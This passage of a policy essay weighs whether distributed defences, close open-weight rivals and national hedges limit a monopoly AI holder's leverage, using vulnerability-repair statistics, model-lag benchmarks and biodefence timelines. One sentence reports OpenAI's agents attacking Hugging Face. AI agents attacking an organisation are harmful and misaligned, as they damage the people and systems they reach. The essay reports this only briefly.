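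Better safety work also tends to require giving more people access, and any of them might leak or steal something. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A custodian would be most securely bound if it sealed the weights and never ran them. It could still protect the model from thieves, but it could not find out how dangerous the model was, correct it, or use it to help anyone repair their software.

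## Do distributed defences and close rivals remove the leverage?

Most ways of binding the holder are unproven, and a custodian that sealed its model completely could help nobody. Defenders of a confined monopoly have a second reply that doesn't depend on the holder's good behaviour. If the countries it might threaten can absorb an attack, repair the damage quickly or retaliate in kind, the threat is much weaker. In the model of concession, absorbing and repairing lower *H*, the harm the holder can do, and the ability to retaliate lowers *p*, the chance that it will attack. Lowering either one reduces what the holder can extract.

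The best-known version of this idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. His essay *My techno-optimism* appeared in late 2023 as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin calls his position "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants people to speed up the technologies that make them harder to attack, such as secure software, air filtration and vaccines. He compares the result to mountains, which are hard to conquer and let people govern themselves, unlike the open steppe.

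Buterin and defenders of a monopoly both support distributed defence, but he offers it as an alternative to concentrating dangerous capabilities, while they see it as a supplement. In a passage Unchained quotes, he objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

### How much defence would be enough?

In the earlier example of a catastrophic capability under a mostly trusted charter, the holder could extract 300. To reduce that to 3 without improving the charter, defences would have to prevent 99% of the harm. A single defence will rarely prevent that much, but several together might. If three independent layers each stop 80% of the harm that reaches them, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, gets through, and the holder can extract 2.4.

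Suppose, however, that all three layers run on the holder's own model, and there is a 10% chance that the holder could switch them off before attacking. The expected share of the harm that gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, and the holder can extract 32. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring this amount below 30, so independence matters more than the number of defences.

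The average level of defence can also be misleading, because a coercer chooses its targets. Woodward and Rogoyski point to "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and will face AI-assisted attackers without being able to adopt AI defences. They apply the same reasoning to countries. Good defences in Germany do little to protect a poorer country whose port authority has not updated its software in years.

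### What early access achieved in 2026

Project Glasswing, the largest test of the defenders' reply so far, gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

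Companies that own their code can fix it quickly. In three weeks, business customers of a separate Anthropic service fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. This is encouraging for defenders because those customers did not need the restricted model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and the maintainers had repaired 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 repairs. The share repaired had risen from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

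The speed at which people can check and repair flaws limits how quickly they get fixed. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair in the spring, and some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Outside experts distrust some of these numbers. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had repaired almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking everyone to take its word. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers and the industry's convention is to wait 90 days before publishing.

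That reason doesn't explain every discrepancy. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its own public ledger after about five months. Anthropic claimed 421 repairs, but the ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws matter most, but anyone can repeat his comparison. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

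Early access clearly helped defenders find flaws, but the number of repairs is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two. Anthropic counts repairs that maintainers have released, but users may not have installed them. Other flaws can also remain after the known ones are repaired, since GPT-6 Cyber found 81 in Firefox after Mozilla had made 271 repairs.

### Days to repair, months to catch up

How well repairs protect a country depends on how long they take compared with how long the holder keeps its lead. The stage lengths below are assumptions. The 14 days for writing a repair is Anthropic's average for serious flaws. The 45 days for installation is based on the custom of waiting about that long after a repair is released before publishing the flaw's details. The 30 days for checking is a guess.

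| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw and report it | 30 |
| Write and release a repair | 14 |
| Install it on most machines | 45 |
| Total | 89 |

If a freely available model will match the holder's in four months, users will have repaired a promptly reported flaw about a month before other attackers can find it. If the lag is seven months, they will have repaired it about four months before. On these figures, early access works well against criminals and against states that don't have the model.

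It works less well against the holder, which knows about the flaw from the first day and decides whether to report it. If the holder keeps the flaw secret, its targets may not be able to find it until they have a comparable model, and their 89-day repair can't start until they do. They would be exposed for about 211 days if that model came four months later and about 302 days if it came seven months later, even if someone used it to check the right program on the day it came out. The holder would probably have found more flaws by then.

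Anthropic's ledger partly guards against a dishonest holder. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Any change to the description would produce a different hash, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not altered its account. However, they cannot tell from the ledger whether Anthropic recorded every flaw it found.

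The timeline also assumes that somebody starts work on each flaw immediately, and the open-source figures show that this often doesn't happen. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three flaws a day. At that rate, the flaws still open in November would take nearly four years to repair, even if no new reports arrived. To clear them in seven months, maintainers would have to work more than six times as fast.

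These rates are rough, because Anthropic removed duplicates between the two dates and may have missed some repairs. Many of the flaws are minor, but even if only half of them mattered, repairing that half would take almost two years at the same pace. The holder's lead would last only months, so defenders could not repair all the flaws it reported before rivals caught up. More money for maintainers might therefore reduce the leverage more than a better model for finding flaws would.

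### How close the rivals are

The best public measurements of the holder's likely lead compare closed models with open-weight models, which no holder can withdraw. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a general index of capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

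The gap is probably wider in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as models released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open models.

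| What the test measured | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cyber capability index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The October figure could mean that the gap stopped closing, or that Epoch AI and AISI measure different things. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

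Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was an early test of that question. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, report that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so average progress is better evidence of a gap. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

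Kimi K3 did worse at turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. It achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Still, Kimi K3 finished the simulated network, and it was released about a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that Kimi K3 could solve some long tasks that had defeated every publicly evaluated model at the end of 2025, though the best closed models remained clearly ahead.

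An unreliable model handicaps a defender less than an attacker. A hospital can run a model against a copy of its own network twenty times without worrying about setting off alarms. If each run independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The hospital can then repair whatever that run exploited. Repeated runs are also affordable. AISI estimated that a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. But repetition will not help much if the model lacks the necessary skill, as may have been the case with Kimi K3 on the Chrome tasks.

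In one practical example of distributed defence, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. It did not need OpenAI's permission or a model as strong as the attacker's.

### Vaccines, masks and early warning

Biological defences can't be sent out like software updates, so they take longer to reach people. Chinese scientists published the covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna gave a volunteer an experimental vaccine 66 days later. Britain began general vaccination in December, nearly eleven months after the sequence appeared. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. That year, the G7 governments backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

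Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. Suppose surveillance detects an outbreak when 100 people are infected, and infections double every week. After 100 days, about two million people would have caught the disease. If masks, ventilation and fewer gatherings lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, the figure would be about 2,700.

Protective equipment could therefore matter as much as the vaccine, by keeping the outbreak small until the vaccine arrives. Governments can stockpile reusable respirators and install air filters years in advance, and both work against many airborne agents, including unidentified ones. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevented more than two-thirds of infections would make the outbreak shrink.

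Surveillance, such as testing sewage and travellers for unfamiliar genetic material, also gives countries more time to respond. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak at 100 infections rather than 10,000 gains between six and seven weeks. But the warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and a country without respirators or laboratories has few ways to act.

A threat could arise much faster or much more slowly than these defences, depending on when one starts counting. AI software can propose toxic molecules in hours, but making a usable biological weapon probably takes even a capable state months or years. Other countries can use that time to prepare general defences, but they probably can't make the right vaccine because they are unlikely to know which agent the holder has chosen.

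General defences would reduce the harm from an engineered epidemic but would do less against a holder that withheld treatment. In 2021 India, a major supplier of covid vaccine to poorer countries, stopped most exports for months to vaccinate its own people. India made no demands, but countries that had counted on those doses had to wait. The best protection against a holder that did make demands would be factories in many countries that can make a vaccine from a published design, but the holder could still refuse to publish the design.

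### Defences that depend on the holder

Software defences have the same weakness. If a country's banks and power companies use the holder's model to find their flaws, the holder regains leverage because it can threaten to cut off their access, as the June directive demonstrated. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that month that security leaders had called for an end to the export controls because limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage.

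In July a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the statement, note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign it as first published. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or open models and would gain from the policy they recommended, but their claim about single points of failure follows from the arithmetic of the three layers.

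How much a cut-off hurts depends on the kind of help the holder provides. A repaired flaw stays repaired after the holder withdraws its model, but a service that watches a network for intruders protects it only while it runs. A country could therefore use the holder's model to strengthen its software and rely on its own tools for daily monitoring. A cut-off would still weaken its defences, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws, but this would happen gradually, and the country could use the time to find another supplier.

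A holder could also share the model's results without letting anyone else run it. For example, an international body might search the world's important software and send every maintainer the flaws in their code. This would reduce the harm that the body and others could do. But the body could withhold some flaws, and no outsider could tell unless somebody else had a comparable model.

### What rivals cost the monopoly

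A comparable model elsewhere would give a threatened country another way to find its own flaws and another supplier if the holder cut it off. It would also end the holder's exclusive control. Defenders of a confined monopoly cannot rely on close rivals to keep the leverage small while asking for a treaty that bans those rivals. Under MAGIC, for example, there could be no lawful successor to Kimi K3. If enforcement worked, the four-to-seven-month gap could grow for as long as the ban lasted.

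Limiting the capabilities to a few holders would provide most of the safety benefit claimed for a monopoly. In the opening example, the chance of a safe year was 37% with a hundred actors and 99% with one. With three it would be 0.99³, or about 97%. The two additional holders would lower the chance of a safe year by two percentage points, but they would give every other country an alternative supplier and a possible protector. Two points a year is a serious loss if the catastrophe is bad enough, and three holders might race one another and take more risks. They might also agree to divide the world's customers among themselves.

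To remove the leverage, the rivals would have to answer to different governments. OpenAI was a useful alternative to Anthropic for the EU in the spring, but by the end of June the US government had intervened with both. Kimi K3's developer was outside American jurisdiction, so the model could help a country that Washington had cut off.

Releasing the weights goes much further than having three holders, because it gives the capability to everyone, including criminals, and nobody can take it back. AISI treats the months before an open model catches up as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. A policy based on this could have a holder keep each cyber model to itself for a fixed period, help everyone repair their software meanwhile, and then let others have an equivalent.

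The holder would always have only a small lead. Such a policy might work for cyber capability if repairs became much faster. It would be reckless for weapons design, because there is no update to install before the release. It might also fail for AI that improves AI, where a lead of a few months could grow into a lasting one.

Buterin dislikes concentrated power but has tried to find a place for some central control. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested requiring large AI chips to get fresh authorisation every week from three international bodies, so that the world could pause AI development in an emergency. The authorisation would cover all the chips or none. Because the bodies could not stop one country's computers while leaving another's running, they could hardly use the switch to extract a tariff cut from a single government. They could threaten everyone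 at once, but that would include their own backers. A chokepoint is useful for coercion because its holder can deny access selectively, and this design removes that ability. For the same reason, it would not help a custodian that has to refuse access to terrorists and allow it to hospitals.

### Hedges for dependent states

Most countries cannot build a rival of their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI, and training a leading model in late 2027 may cost one to three billion dollars. They conclude that other states should seek assured access and good fallbacks, and they recommend combining several hedges because each is weak alone.

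The first is a negotiated guarantee of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the producing state breaks its word. This would have helped in June, when the government gave no notice. But the guarantee is a promise by the stronger party, and it becomes less reliable as that party's lead grows. The producer may also demand concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a large AI campus. This falls short of broad coercion, because the conditions concerned technology and the deal was for chips and data centres rather than a restricted model. But it shows a producing state trading access for changes in another country's foreign relations.

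A guarantee is worth more if the dependent state can retaliate. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of the chips themselves. If the Netherlands or Taiwan were cut off from AI, its government could respond by cutting off hardware supplies, though this would also do great harm at home. Most countries have no comparable way to retaliate.

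The second hedge is to run models on domestic hardware. Building enough computing capacity for its government and essential services would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The third hedge, open-weight models, would give the country models that no foreign government could switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service. But the weights are useless without hardware to run them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

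These two hedges weaken the power to withhold more than the power to attack. If the holder's model protects a country's hospitals to a value of 100 and a stored open model would give them 70, the country loses 30 in a cut-off instead of 100. But a stored model does not improve, so a holder whose attacks keep getting better could eventually overcome it. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity". The supply of new open models isn't certain. According to reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and China could keep its next generation closed.

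Pooling is meant to make these measures affordable. The EU plans four or five shared sites with about 100,000 chips each, whereas a single American data centre, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Pooling would also make it harder to coerce the weakest member on its own, provided that the members kept sharing under pressure. If one government controlled the site, the others would depend on that government instead of a more distant one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of these measures still depend on the United States, the country they are meant to guard against.

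They also recommend spending on skilled staff and on ordinary security, such as prompt repairs and better password control. In August they could say that AI did not yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. The Zero Energy result in December weakens that claim somewhat. Ordinary security is still probably the best use of a small budget, since it protects a country against all attackers, not only the holder, and recent attackers have mostly used old weaknesses.

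These hedges all take time to build. The United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service. Its European allies decided to build their own satellite system, Galileo, which began offering services in December 2016.
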